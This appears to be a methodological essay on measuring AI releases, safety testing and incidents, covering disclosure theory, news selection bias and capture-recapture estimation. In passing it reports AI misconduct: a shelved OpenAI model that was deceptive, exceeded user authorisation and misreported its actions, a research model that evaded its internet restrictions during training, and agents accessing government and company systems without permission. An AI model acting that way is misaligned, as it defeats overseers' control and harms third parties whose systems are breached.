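If half of the companies tested their models, a researcher would find only about 29 published results from 50 tested models. The published scores would average about 71, although the average across all 50 tested models is 50. The researcher would therefore underestimate how much testing was done and overestimate how well the models scored.

Richarson also cites Verrecchia's later result that more precise information lowers the threshold for disclosure, because withholding it does the company more harm. If that applies to AI, better tests could lead companies to publish more results even if they test no more models.

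Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested unravelling with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*. Senders had private information, and receivers had to guess what it meant when a sender stayed silent. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

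The laboratory result is a serious problem for the prediction of full disclosure, although the participants were not corporate customers. Unravelling requires an audience that assumes the worst when a company discloses nothing. An article on VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence".

### Which assumptions fit AI developers

The assumption that everyone knows who has tested is reasonable for some companies. A large developer under SB 53 must publish a framework and summarise its risk assessments, so a missing summary stands out. The assumption is much less reasonable for the nine Chinese developers in SemiAnalysis's review. Dye's theory fits their case well, because a developer that published nothing may have run no tests, run them privately, or found something embarrassing.

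Disclosure also has the costs Verrecchia describes. Kolt and colleagues mention the loss of trade secrets, damage to reputation and lawsuits. Disclosure also gives critics specific claims to check. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a vaguer framework would have given OpenAI's critics less to check.

The rule against lying holds only partly. SB 53 bans the developers it covers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but customers can rarely repeat a company's tests, as the 2025 Transparency Index showed. A company can also easily publish a statement like "we tested Tarn-4 for safety", which gives it less reason to stay silent but tells customers little.

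Safety results also can't always be ranked from bad to good. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" stage in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, the model could find new vulnerabilities and develop attacks on secure systems without step-by-step human help. This result is alarming, but it also advertises a very capable product. Its publication is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would publish bad news with no commercial upside.

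The weakest assumption is probably that the audience is sceptical when a result is missing. In the laboratory, people became sceptical only after repeated feedback, and AI customers seldom learn what an unpublished test found. Investors and regulators may be more suspicious. On balance, theory gives no reason to expect AI developers to disclose everything, and a missing result shouldn't be coded as either "not tested" or "tested badly".

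### What protests and wars show about news selection

Sociologists have long counted protests from newspapers and have often checked those counts against other records. *The Use of Newspaper Data in the Study of Collective Action* (Earl, Martin and colleagues, 2004) reviewed the results. Newspapers reported nearly half of events in four Swiss cities and in Madison, Wisconsin, but a much smaller share in Washington, D.C., and Minsk. Another study found that newspapers reported 78% of rallies.

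The event, the news organisation and the issue all affected coverage. Newspapers were more likely to report large, violent or nearby protests, and the use of sound equipment made a difference. Coverage was also more likely if the city had a wire service or the protest was connected to something already in the news, such as a fight over legislation.

Earl and colleagues point out that a low coverage rate is not a bias in itself, since a 5% sample would be fine if it were representative. They also warn that differences between codebooks can be mistaken for selection by journalists. Researchers studying political violence and coups in 30 African countries expected serious selection bias, but once they controlled for coding differences, what remained had no effect on their estimates.

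The evidence on whether selection bias stays constant over time is mixed. Researchers found fairly similar biases in news coverage of Washington protests in 1982 and 1991, but another study found that the sources of bias in Madison's local papers changed between 1993 and 1996. A constant bias would leave growth rates in AI counts intact, but a changing one can make the counts rise even when the number of actual releases or disclosures does not.

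Accuracy is less of a concern once a newspaper reports an event. Earl and colleagues found that basic facts such as who, where and when were mostly reliable, and that the usual fault was leaving details out. Journalists' impressions were more open to bias. This suggests that news stories are more reliable for an AI model's name and release date than for whether its launch was "responsible" or "reckless".

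A study of the war in Afghanistan clearly shows how selection can mislead. In *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, Weidmann (2016) asked whether mobile phone coverage leads to more insurgent violence. Phones might help insurgents organise, but they might also help news of an attack reach journalists. Either effect would lead a researcher who counts attacks from news reports to find more violence in areas with phone coverage.

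Weidmann took a military dataset of almost all insurgent attacks and coded which ones appeared in the international news. Phone coverage strongly predicted whether an attack was reported. Phones appeared to increase violence when only the reported attacks were counted, but the full military data showed no effect.

He also proposed a test for researchers without military data. Journalists will report an attack that kills 20 people whether or not the area has phone coverage. If selective reporting creates the apparent effect of phones, that effect should shrink as researchers look at deadlier attacks. Weidmann found this pattern when he reanalysed an earlier study of phones and violence in Africa. The point is still in dispute. *A re-assessment of reporting bias in event-based violence data* (2017) extended his work with several sensitivity analyses, and at least some of them showed no sign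 of reporting bias.

A problem like the one with phones can arise in AI counts. Suppose a researcher counts product launches in press releases to test whether AI writing tools help companies launch more products. The tools may speed up product development, but they also make press releases easier to write, so the count could rise even if the number of launches did not. Liang and colleagues found that language models wrote a growing share of press releases, so this may already be affecting such counts.

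Weidmann's test also works reasonably well for launches. A researcher can compare growth in flagship launches, which almost always get coverage, with growth in small-model launches. If only the small-model launches increase, better coverage may be the reason, but developers may instead have started to release more small models.

The test could fail badly for safety incidents. Protesters generally want attention and an attack has witnesses, but a company may be the only one that knows what its model did. Journalists are more interested in serious incidents, but those are also more damaging for the company to reveal. The record might therefore be least complete for severe incidents, rather than most complete.

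AI researchers also have no equivalent of the military data from Afghanistan. Protest researchers can sometimes use police records, though Earl and colleagues note that official records are often incomplete too. A developer, however, doesn't need a permit to train a model and keep it unreleased. Companies do publish launch posts on their own websites, so researchers who read those directly don't have to depend on which launches journalists choose to cover.

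### Models that the public never gets

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did more than users had authorised. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

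Neither a count of releases nor a count of developers' launch posts would include GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Jain told the newspaper that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the report didn't name them. His statement reaches only level 2 on the scale described earlier, yet it revealed more about how OpenAI makes release decisions than many launch posts that include a score.

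Leaving out shelved models makes the industry's work look better than it is. If developers test ten models and shelve the two that fail, the public record will show eight passes out of eight, while the true pass rate is 80%. The Free Press Journal calls GPT-6.1 Astra a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. Such decisions may be rare, or the public may just rarely hear of them.

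Internal models are even harder to count. Mint describes another OpenAI research model, separate from GPT-6.1 Astra, that the public learned about only because it misbehaved. The model was supposed to train offline, but on 20 September it got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

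A list of internal models compiled from reports of misbehaviour would be too short and far too alarming. It would omit models that worked without incident and models whose misbehaviour nobody noticed or disclosed. It makes sense to record the reported models in a separate table, with a note on how each became public, and never to calculate a rate of misbehaviour from that table.

Internal use can also distort release counts by delaying releases. Suppose Tarn and its competitors together finish one model a month and release it a month later. Starting with January's model, they use each new model internally for four months before releasing it. December's model still comes out in January, but January's doesn't come out until May. That year has nine releases instead of 12, although development never slowed, and the next year has 12 again. Anyone who saw only the releases might conclude that the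 industry had paused and then sped up.

If developers never release some models, a count of releases permanently understates how many they built. Suppose Tarn finishes three models one year and releases all of them, then finishes four the next year and keeps two for its own research. Its release count falls from three to two while its output rises by a third.

### Bad news arrives late

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the public didn't find out until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in parliament, and Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) adds the meeting on 1 September and the date of the public statement.

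| Date | Event | Days since breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Australia's deputy prime minister and doesn't mention it | 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a mailbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
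| 11 September | Government staff see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach by this point | 92 |
| 23 September | The prime minister makes it public | 96 |

(Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, probably because it was still 18 June in the United States.)

The 96 days combine at least three kinds of delay. For up to 54 of them, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. It found out through a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI was responsible for the next 29 days. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company said it had been "validating and investigating the facts". The last 13 days came after OpenAI told the government, whose staff worried that the company might announce the breach before they were ready.

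Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable, and he had a good case on this point. The time needed to check the facts doesn't explain why Altman said nothing to the deputy prime minister or why the company used a public mailbox, where the email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours.

The delay also distorts incident counts. A count published on 31 August would have shown nothing for this portal. If every incident took 96 days to become public, a count published on 31 December would miss everything after 26 September. The most recent months in an incident count will therefore tend to look safer than they were. Launch counts are much less affected, because developers usually announce launches on the day.

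Other delays in 2026 varied widely. According to Mynavi News, Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems without permission during safety tests in May, 110 to 140 days earlier. OpenAI reported the training incident of 20 September five days after it happened. Faster detection must explain part of the difference, because OpenAI's monitoring caught that incident within minutes.

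Several old incidents thus became public in September. That month would look exceptionally dangerous on a chart by disclosure date, even though some of the incidents happened in May and June. A table of incidents needs the dates of occurrence and disclosure, and the date the developer found out, if available.

A cluster of disclosures may also reflect how hard companies are looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while searching for misaligned behaviour in past runs, and Rai reports that the company expected it might find more. A developer that never reviewed its old runs would have fewer incidents to report, but that would not be evidence that its models were safer.

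Companies sometimes reveal damaging facts about themselves, partly because others might do it first. In *Strategic Reporting*, Gibilisco and Steinberg model a similar choice by governments at war, which may admit to illegitimate violence, such as killing civilians, even though they can lose public support by doing so. In the model, NGOs may investigate. An AI company faces a comparable risk of exposure after a breach of someone else's computers, because the victim may find the evidence. The risk is much lower for a failure that stays inside the company's own systems, so public incident lists will probably overrepresent breaches of outside computers relative to internal failures.

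The same preference for good news affects documents as well as incidents, as Zhu's study of revised safety frameworks showed.

### Safety work that goes unmentioned

Selection can also make companies look less careful than they are. Safety work often stays out of public view for reasons other than embarrassment, such as confidentiality agreements, the risk of helping attackers, and a lack of press interest.

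In the earlier example, developers announced 36 tested models and 36 untested ones, so selective announcement raised the apparent share with tests from the true 40% to 50%. That assumed researchers could tell which announced models had been tested. If developers mention the tests for only half of the tested models, researchers will find tests for 18 of the 72 announced models, or 25%, which is 15 points below the true share.

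Confidentiality most affects work that companies do with governments or outside testers, such as the model reports they send to the EU's AI Office. Other results are dangerous to publish in full. The results of a biological test, for example, might reveal which questions a model answers well enough to help someone build a weapon. The White House and Seoul commitments both allowed for such cases. A codebook can give redacted results their own category, so that a company that says it ran a test but is withholding the results isn't counted the same as one that says nothing.

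The Medicare breach also shows why some secrecy is reasonable. OpenAI's email described a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions without an account or password. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and was still securing the system that week. A public post in August could have alerted attackers to the weakness before anyone had fixed it. That was a good reason to delay the public announcement, but also a reason to tell the agency sooner.

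Journalists are less interested in safety work that goes well. Earl and colleagues found that newspapers preferred large, violent and unusual events. With the same preference, journalists would cover an AI agent that hacks a government website over 50 routine tests in which nothing happened. Companies are more likely to publicise the routine tests. Counts based only on launch posts will therefore tend to include too many successes, and counts based only on news will tend to include too many failures. Recording the source of each safety fact lets readers see how much the result depends on the choice of sources.

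## Estimating what the counts miss

Testing a script on hand-labelled texts shows how many launches it missed in the collected texts, but not how many those texts never mentioned. Researchers can estimate some of the missing launches by comparing two separately compiled lists, a method called capture-recapture.

Biologists use capture-recapture to count animals. They might tag 100 fish in a lake, release them, and catch another batch a week later. If half the new batch have tags, the 100 tagged fish were probably about half the fish in the lake, which gives an estimate of 200. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions two uses outside biology: estimating the number of faults in a large codebase and of academic articles on a topic.

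### The basic formula

Suppose Tarn's observers compile a list of 60 releases from the news and another of 50 from developers' changelogs, with 40 on both. The news list therefore contains 80% of the changelog releases. If the changelog releases are typical of all releases, the news list should also contain about 80% of the total. Since 60 is 80% of 75, there were probably about 75 releases.

Call the sizes of the lists *n*₁ and *n*₂, the overlap *m* and the unknown total *N*. The reasoning above is that

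*m* / *n*₂ ≈ *n*₁ / *N*,

and solving for *N* gives the Lincoln–Petersen formula:

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75.

The two lists contain 70 different releases between them, so the formula implies that both lists missed about five.

The formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer when there is no overlap. In 1951 the statistician Douglas Chapman published a version that handles small samples better:

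*N* ≈ (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1.

This gives 74.9 for Tarn's observers, almost the same as before. But for lists of six and five releases with one in common, Lincoln–Petersen gives 30 and Chapman gives 20.

The usual standard error for Chapman's estimate is

√[(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)(*n*₁ − *m*)(*n*₂ − *m*) / ((*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2))],

or about 3 here. The 95% confidence interval runs from 70, the number of releases already found, to about 81.

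### What the formula assumes

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives four conditions for using the method, and lists of AI releases can violate all of them.

| Assumption | How AI lists can break it | Effect on the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The population is closed, so both lists cover the same fixed set of releases | One list dates a model to its December preview and the other to its January launch | Too high |
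| The researcher matches entries correctly | One list has Tarn-3 and the other has its later name, Tarn Pro | Too high if matches are missed, too low if different models are matched |
| The lists are independent | Both lists rely on the same press releases | Too low |
| Every release has the same chance of being on a given list | Both lists catch flagships more often than minor models | Too low |

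The French researchers easily met the first condition because they were counting people who had already died. Releases from a past year meet it almost as easily, provided both lists use the same definition of a release and cover the same dates and developers.

Matching takes more work. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population*, a study of seven cities in Cambodia, warns that missed matches would inflate its estimates. If Tarn's observers missed five of their 40 matches, the estimated total would rise from 75 to 86.

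False alarms also raise the estimate, because a partnership that a script mislabels as a launch will rarely appear in a changelog. If ten of the 60 news entries were false alarms, removing them would lower the estimate from 75 to about 63. Both lists therefore need cleaning before they are compared.

The last two conditions are the most troublesome. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* points out that neither can be tested directly with only two sources.

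### Flagships and minor models

The estimate can be badly wrong if some models are more likely to be listed than others, even if neither list copies the other. Suppose developers release 40 flagship models and 60 minor ones. Each list includes 90% of the flagship models, but one includes 30% of the minor models and the other 20%.

| | True number | List one | List two | Expected overlap | Estimate |
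| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagship models | 40 | 36 | 36 | 32.4 | 40 |
| Minor models | 60 | 18 | 12 | 3.6 | 60 |
| All models together | 100 | 54 | 48 | 36 | 72 |

Pooling the models gives an estimate of 54 × 48 / 36 = 72 releases, which is 28 too low because the releases on list one aren't typical. Two-thirds of them are flagships, which list two is also more likely to include, so list two contains 67% of the releases on list one but only 48% of all releases.

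The two lists together contain 66 models. They missed 34 others, nearly all of them minor, but the pooled estimate implies that they missed only six. Its confidence interval, 66 to about 78, also excludes the true total of 100. The interval allows only for chance in which releases ended up on which list, not for a false assumption.

Estimating the two groups separately recovers the correct totals of 40 and 60. The researcher has to sort the models by something other than press coverage, such as price or the developer's description, because sorting by coverage would put a flagship that the press ignored among the minor models.

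Separate estimates are also less precise. The expected overlap for minor models is only 3.6, and the actual overlap could easily be from two to five. An overlap of two gives an estimate of 108 minor models, while five gives 43. This wide range is still more useful than a precise but wrong total of 72.

### Evidence from news reports

Political scientists have used this method on news reports. Hendrix and Salehyan (2015), in *No News Is Good News*, compared Associated Press and Agence France-Presse reports of conflict events in Africa. They estimated that the two agencies together captured about 76% of all events, missing about 32 for every 100 they reported.

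The agencies missed far fewer of the more significant events. Both were more likely to report an event if it was deadly or large, or if it involved government repression. The flagship example has the same pattern, so if the 76% comes from pooling all events, the true figure is probably lower.

*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) uses a statistical model that allows for links between sources and lets the chance of a report depend on how many people died. The records contained 1,562 deadly incidents from 2014 to 2025, and the paper estimates that the true number was between 2,200 and 2,591. By that estimate, the records included 60–71% of incidents but 66–85% of deaths, because the missing incidents tended to involve fewer deaths.

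These percentages shouldn't be applied to AI launches, which companies usually want people to hear about, but the pattern probably still holds. A news-based count of flagship models may need almost no correction, while a count of every small variant could need a large one.

### Lists that copy one another

If a reporter finds a launch on a developer's blog and a database editor finds it in the reporter's story, the launch appears on three lists because of one blog post. The overlap then depends more on which lists draw on each other than on how many launches they all missed. It will usually be too large, which makes the estimate too low.

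Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, showed how much dependence between lists can affect an estimate. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics had used two lists, which it assumed were independent, to estimate that police killed 7,427 people in 2003–2009 and 2011. But 26 states had relied solely on public media to find deaths for one of the lists, and a killing that drew media attention may also have been more likely to appear on the other.

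With only two lists, Lum and Ball couldn't measure the dependence, so they used estimates from homicide data in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, where they had at least three lists for each country. If the American lists were similarly dependent, police killed about 10,000 people. The two lists contained 5,324 killings, so they would have missed nearly half.

The same correction works for AI releases. The number missing from both lists is

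odds ratio × (only on list one × only on list two) / on both.

The odds ratio measures how strongly the lists are linked. It is 1 if they are independent and above 1 if a release on one list is more likely to be on the other. Lum and Ball's total of 10,000 implies an odds ratio of about 2.4.

Tarn's observers have 20 releases only on the news list, 10 only on the changelog list and 40 on both. The formula gives 5 missing releases if the lists are independent, 12 if the odds ratio is 2.4 and 25 if it is 5, for totals of 75, 82 and 95. Homicide lists are a doubtful guide to AI lists, so the observers should publish results for several odds ratios. In the flagship example, unequal chances had the same effect as an odds ratio of 5.7, so trying values only up to 2 or 3 could make the estimates too low.

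### Which lists could serve

| List | What it adds | Problem when comparing it with other lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News-based list | Developers that nobody was following | Much of the coverage repeats launch posts |
| Developers' model lists and changelogs | Versions that got no publicity | Reporters can learn of new models from them |
| Open-weight repositories, such as Hugging Face | Downloadable models from small developers | They can't contain the weights of closed models |
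| Epoch AI's database | Research models and older models | Epoch's staff search the news and developers' announcements |
| GovAI's dataset | Four large developers over eight years | It covers only those four and relies on public sources |

For closed models, the best pair is probably the news list and the developers' own model lists. Changelogs include versions that no journalist would write about, so the two should be less closely linked than most pairs. For open-weight models, a repository can replace the changelogs. The count should include only models from developers' official accounts, since other users upload many modified copies.

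Comparing a repository with the news for all models together would overestimate the total. Suppose there are 50 open models and 50 closed ones. News reports cover 20 of the open models and 30 of the closed ones, and the repository lists 40 of the open models and none of the closed ones. If the lists are independent for open models, the overlap is 16, and the formula gives 50 × 40 / 16 = 125 models instead of 100. Using only the open models gives 20 × 40 / 16 = 50, which is correct.

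Epoch AI's database is a poor choice to pair with a news list because it draws on the news. Splitting the database into models with papers and models in the news would not work either. It links each model to the best available source, preferably a paper or technical report, and uses announcements and news articles only when there is no such document. A model with both a paper and heavy press coverage might be linked only to the paper. The two lists would therefore have almost no overlap, which would make the estimated total far too high.

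Zens and Sigman faced a milder version of this problem. A single team had compiled the records they used and noted the sources for each incident, though perhaps not every source. Zens and Sigman grouped the sources into four broad types, such as media and official bodies, partly because the team was more likely to have noted at least one media report than every one.

The simplest remedy for two very closely linked lists is to merge them. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* describes two official sources of death records that were highly interdependent. The researchers combined them and compared the result with church records. A researcher counting AI releases could merge Epoch's database with a news list and compare the merged list with changelogs.

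GovAI's dataset is better suited to a spot check, in which a researcher could count how many of its releases another list had missed. The researcher would learn little about small developers, which likely account for most of the missing releases.

### What a third list adds

Two lists give three counts: releases on both, only on the first, and only on the second. If releases on one list may be more or less likely to appear on the other, there are four unknowns, so three counts aren't enough to estimate the total. Three lists give seven counts, which are just enough to estimate the total and a link between each pair of lists.

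For this reason, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources. Researchers often don't have that many, and only one study in the review used three databases.

With a third list, the researcher can estimate the links between pairs of lists, but still has to choose which links to allow. Three lists give eight possible combinations of links, as *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* notes, and these can produce very different totals. If a third list in the flagship example catches 90% of the flagships and 25% of the minor models, the expected counts are as follows.

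| Where the release appears | Releases |
| --- | --- |
| On all three lists | 30.06 |
| Only on lists one and two | 5.94 |
| Only on lists one and three | 6.84 |
| Only on lists two and three | 5.34 |
| Only on list one | 11.16 |
| Only on list two | 6.66 |
| Only on list three | 8.76 |
| On no list (unknown to the researcher) | 25.24 |

Treating all three lists as independent gives a total of about 78. Allowing every pair to be linked, the number on no list is the count for all three lists times the three single-list counts, divided by the three two-list counts:

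(30.06 × 11.16 × 6.66 × 8.76) / (5.94 × 6.84 × 5.34) ≈ 90.

Adding the 75 releases that appear on at least one list gives an estimated total of 165. The true total is still 100, so this estimate is 65 too high, while the other model's is 22 too low.

The larger estimate assumes that lists one and two are as closely linked for releases missing from list three as for releases on it. In this example, their odds ratio is about 7 for releases on list three, which are mostly flagships, but 2 for the rest. A third list helps most when the main problem is copying between lists, but it doesn't remove the need to separate flagships from minor models.

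If a researcher can't separate them, a minimum is safer than a single estimate. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* used a lower-bound estimator by the statistician Anne Chao because milder cases of whooping cough were less likely to get into the records. For three lists of similar size that don't copy one another, a simple version is

minimum total = releases found + (on exactly one list)² / (3 × on exactly two lists).

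In the example, this gives 74.8 + 26.58² / (3 × 18.12), or about 88. A report of "at least 88 releases" would be correct, apart from the usual sampling error.

More lists would help, but as *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) explains, any estimate of the cases missing from every list still needs an assumption that is hard to verify, because nobody can observe those cases.

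### Models and tests that no list could contain

Capture-recapture can only estimate the number of releases that had some chance of appearing on a list. If Tarn keeps a model for its own staff and nobody mentions it in public, the model has no chance of appearing, and adding more public lists wouldn't change that. The same is true of a safety test whose results stay inside the company.

For these cases, a researcher can give the lowest and highest values that fit the evidence. The SemiAnalysis review matched safety results to 31 of 857 Chinese releases, or 3.6%. If the published results are genuine, the developers tested at least 3.6% of the releases. They may have tested all the others privately, so the highest possible share is 100%.

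This range is almost useless for judging the developers, but the published results don't support a narrower one. Private evidence could narrow the range a lot. The examples below use SemiAnalysis's totals with invented findings.

An audit would be the most informative. Suppose an auditor with access to company records picks 100 of the 826 releases without a published result at random, and finds that developers tested 60 of them. The estimated share tested is

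(31 + 0.60 × 826) / 857 ≈ 61%.

With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 70%. The auditor must choose the releases, because the companies could otherwise offer the 100 they had tested most thoroughly.

A survey is cheaper but usually leaves gaps. For example, the Future of Life Institute's survey of AI companies for its winter index had six questions about outside safety testing before deployment. A survey would need separate questions about each release to narrow these bounds.

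Suppose companies answer for 500 of the 857 releases, saying they tested 300 and didn't test 200. Six of the other 357 have published test results. Between 306 (36%) and 657 (77%) of all the releases were then tested. If the releases without answers were tested at the same rate as the others, the share would be about 60%, but companies with little testing to report may be less likely to answer. Even the wider range depends on companies answering honestly and defining a test the same way.

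Regulators could help narrow the bounds on the share of releases tested without naming any company. If a regulator announced that it had received test results for 400 of the releases, the lower bound would rise to 47%. The upper bound would stay at 100% unless the regulator also said how many releases had gone untested. Both totals would therefore be worth requesting, along with the number of tested releases that already had a public result.

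Some anonymised figures already exist, but they don't help much yet. ChinAI reports that in July 2025 CAICT, the Chinese government research institute, released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, with most results anonymised. If all 15 models are among SemiAnalysis's 857 releases, the lower bound would rise from 3.6% to 5.4% if none already had a matched result, and wouldn't change if they all did. CAICT's tests also count only towards the share of models tested by anyone, not the share tested by their developers.

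Bounds also limit what a researcher can say about trends. If the share tested was between 20% and 60% one year and between 50% and 90% the next, it could have risen by as much as 70 points or fallen by as much as 10.

The number of unreleased models is even harder to bound, because there is no obvious maximum. A total from the European Commission could at least raise the minimum. If it announced that companies had notified it of 45 models above the EU's compute threshold, and researchers knew of only 38, at least seven models would be missing from the researchers' list. Some might be internal, and others might be public models whose compute the researchers had underestimated.

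### What to publish with a count

A published count should give readers enough material to repeat it and to see how much the answer depends on the researcher's choices.

| Item | What to publish |
| --- | --- |
| The list itself | One row per model version, with the developer, dates, level of access, sources and safety codes |
| Codebook | The full rules, with examples of difficult cases and any changes made during coding |
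| Search date | The day the search ended, along with the queries and sources |
| Archived copies | A saved copy of every page behind an entry, with the date of the copy |
| Error rates | Precision, recall and agreement between coders, broken down by year and language where possible |
| Alternative definitions | Totals by family and by version, for example, or with and without limited releases |
| A range | The number found, the estimated total under different assumptions, and bounds for whatever stayed private |

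If copyright prevents a researcher from republishing the archived news stories, links to public archives are the next best thing.

Epoch AI's documentation is a good example of how to describe a dataset. It defines each field, gives the share of models with an entry, and usually includes a sample value. Notes fields record the evidence and reasoning behind particular values. The field for how people can access a model, for instance, has an entry for 2,881 of 3,731 models, or 77%. Anyone using the database to count publicly available models has to decide how to treat the other 850, and should tell readers what they decided.

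The result itself can still be short. Suppose Tarn's observers found published safety results for 18 of their 70 releases. They could write:

We found 70 releases from 2027 in a search that ended on 15 March 2028, counting each size of a model separately. Allowing for releases that both our lists missed, we estimate a total of 75 to 95. Counting each model family once, we found 41 releases. Developers published safety results for 18 of the 70 releases. They may have tested others without publishing the results, so the share they tested is between 26% and 100%.
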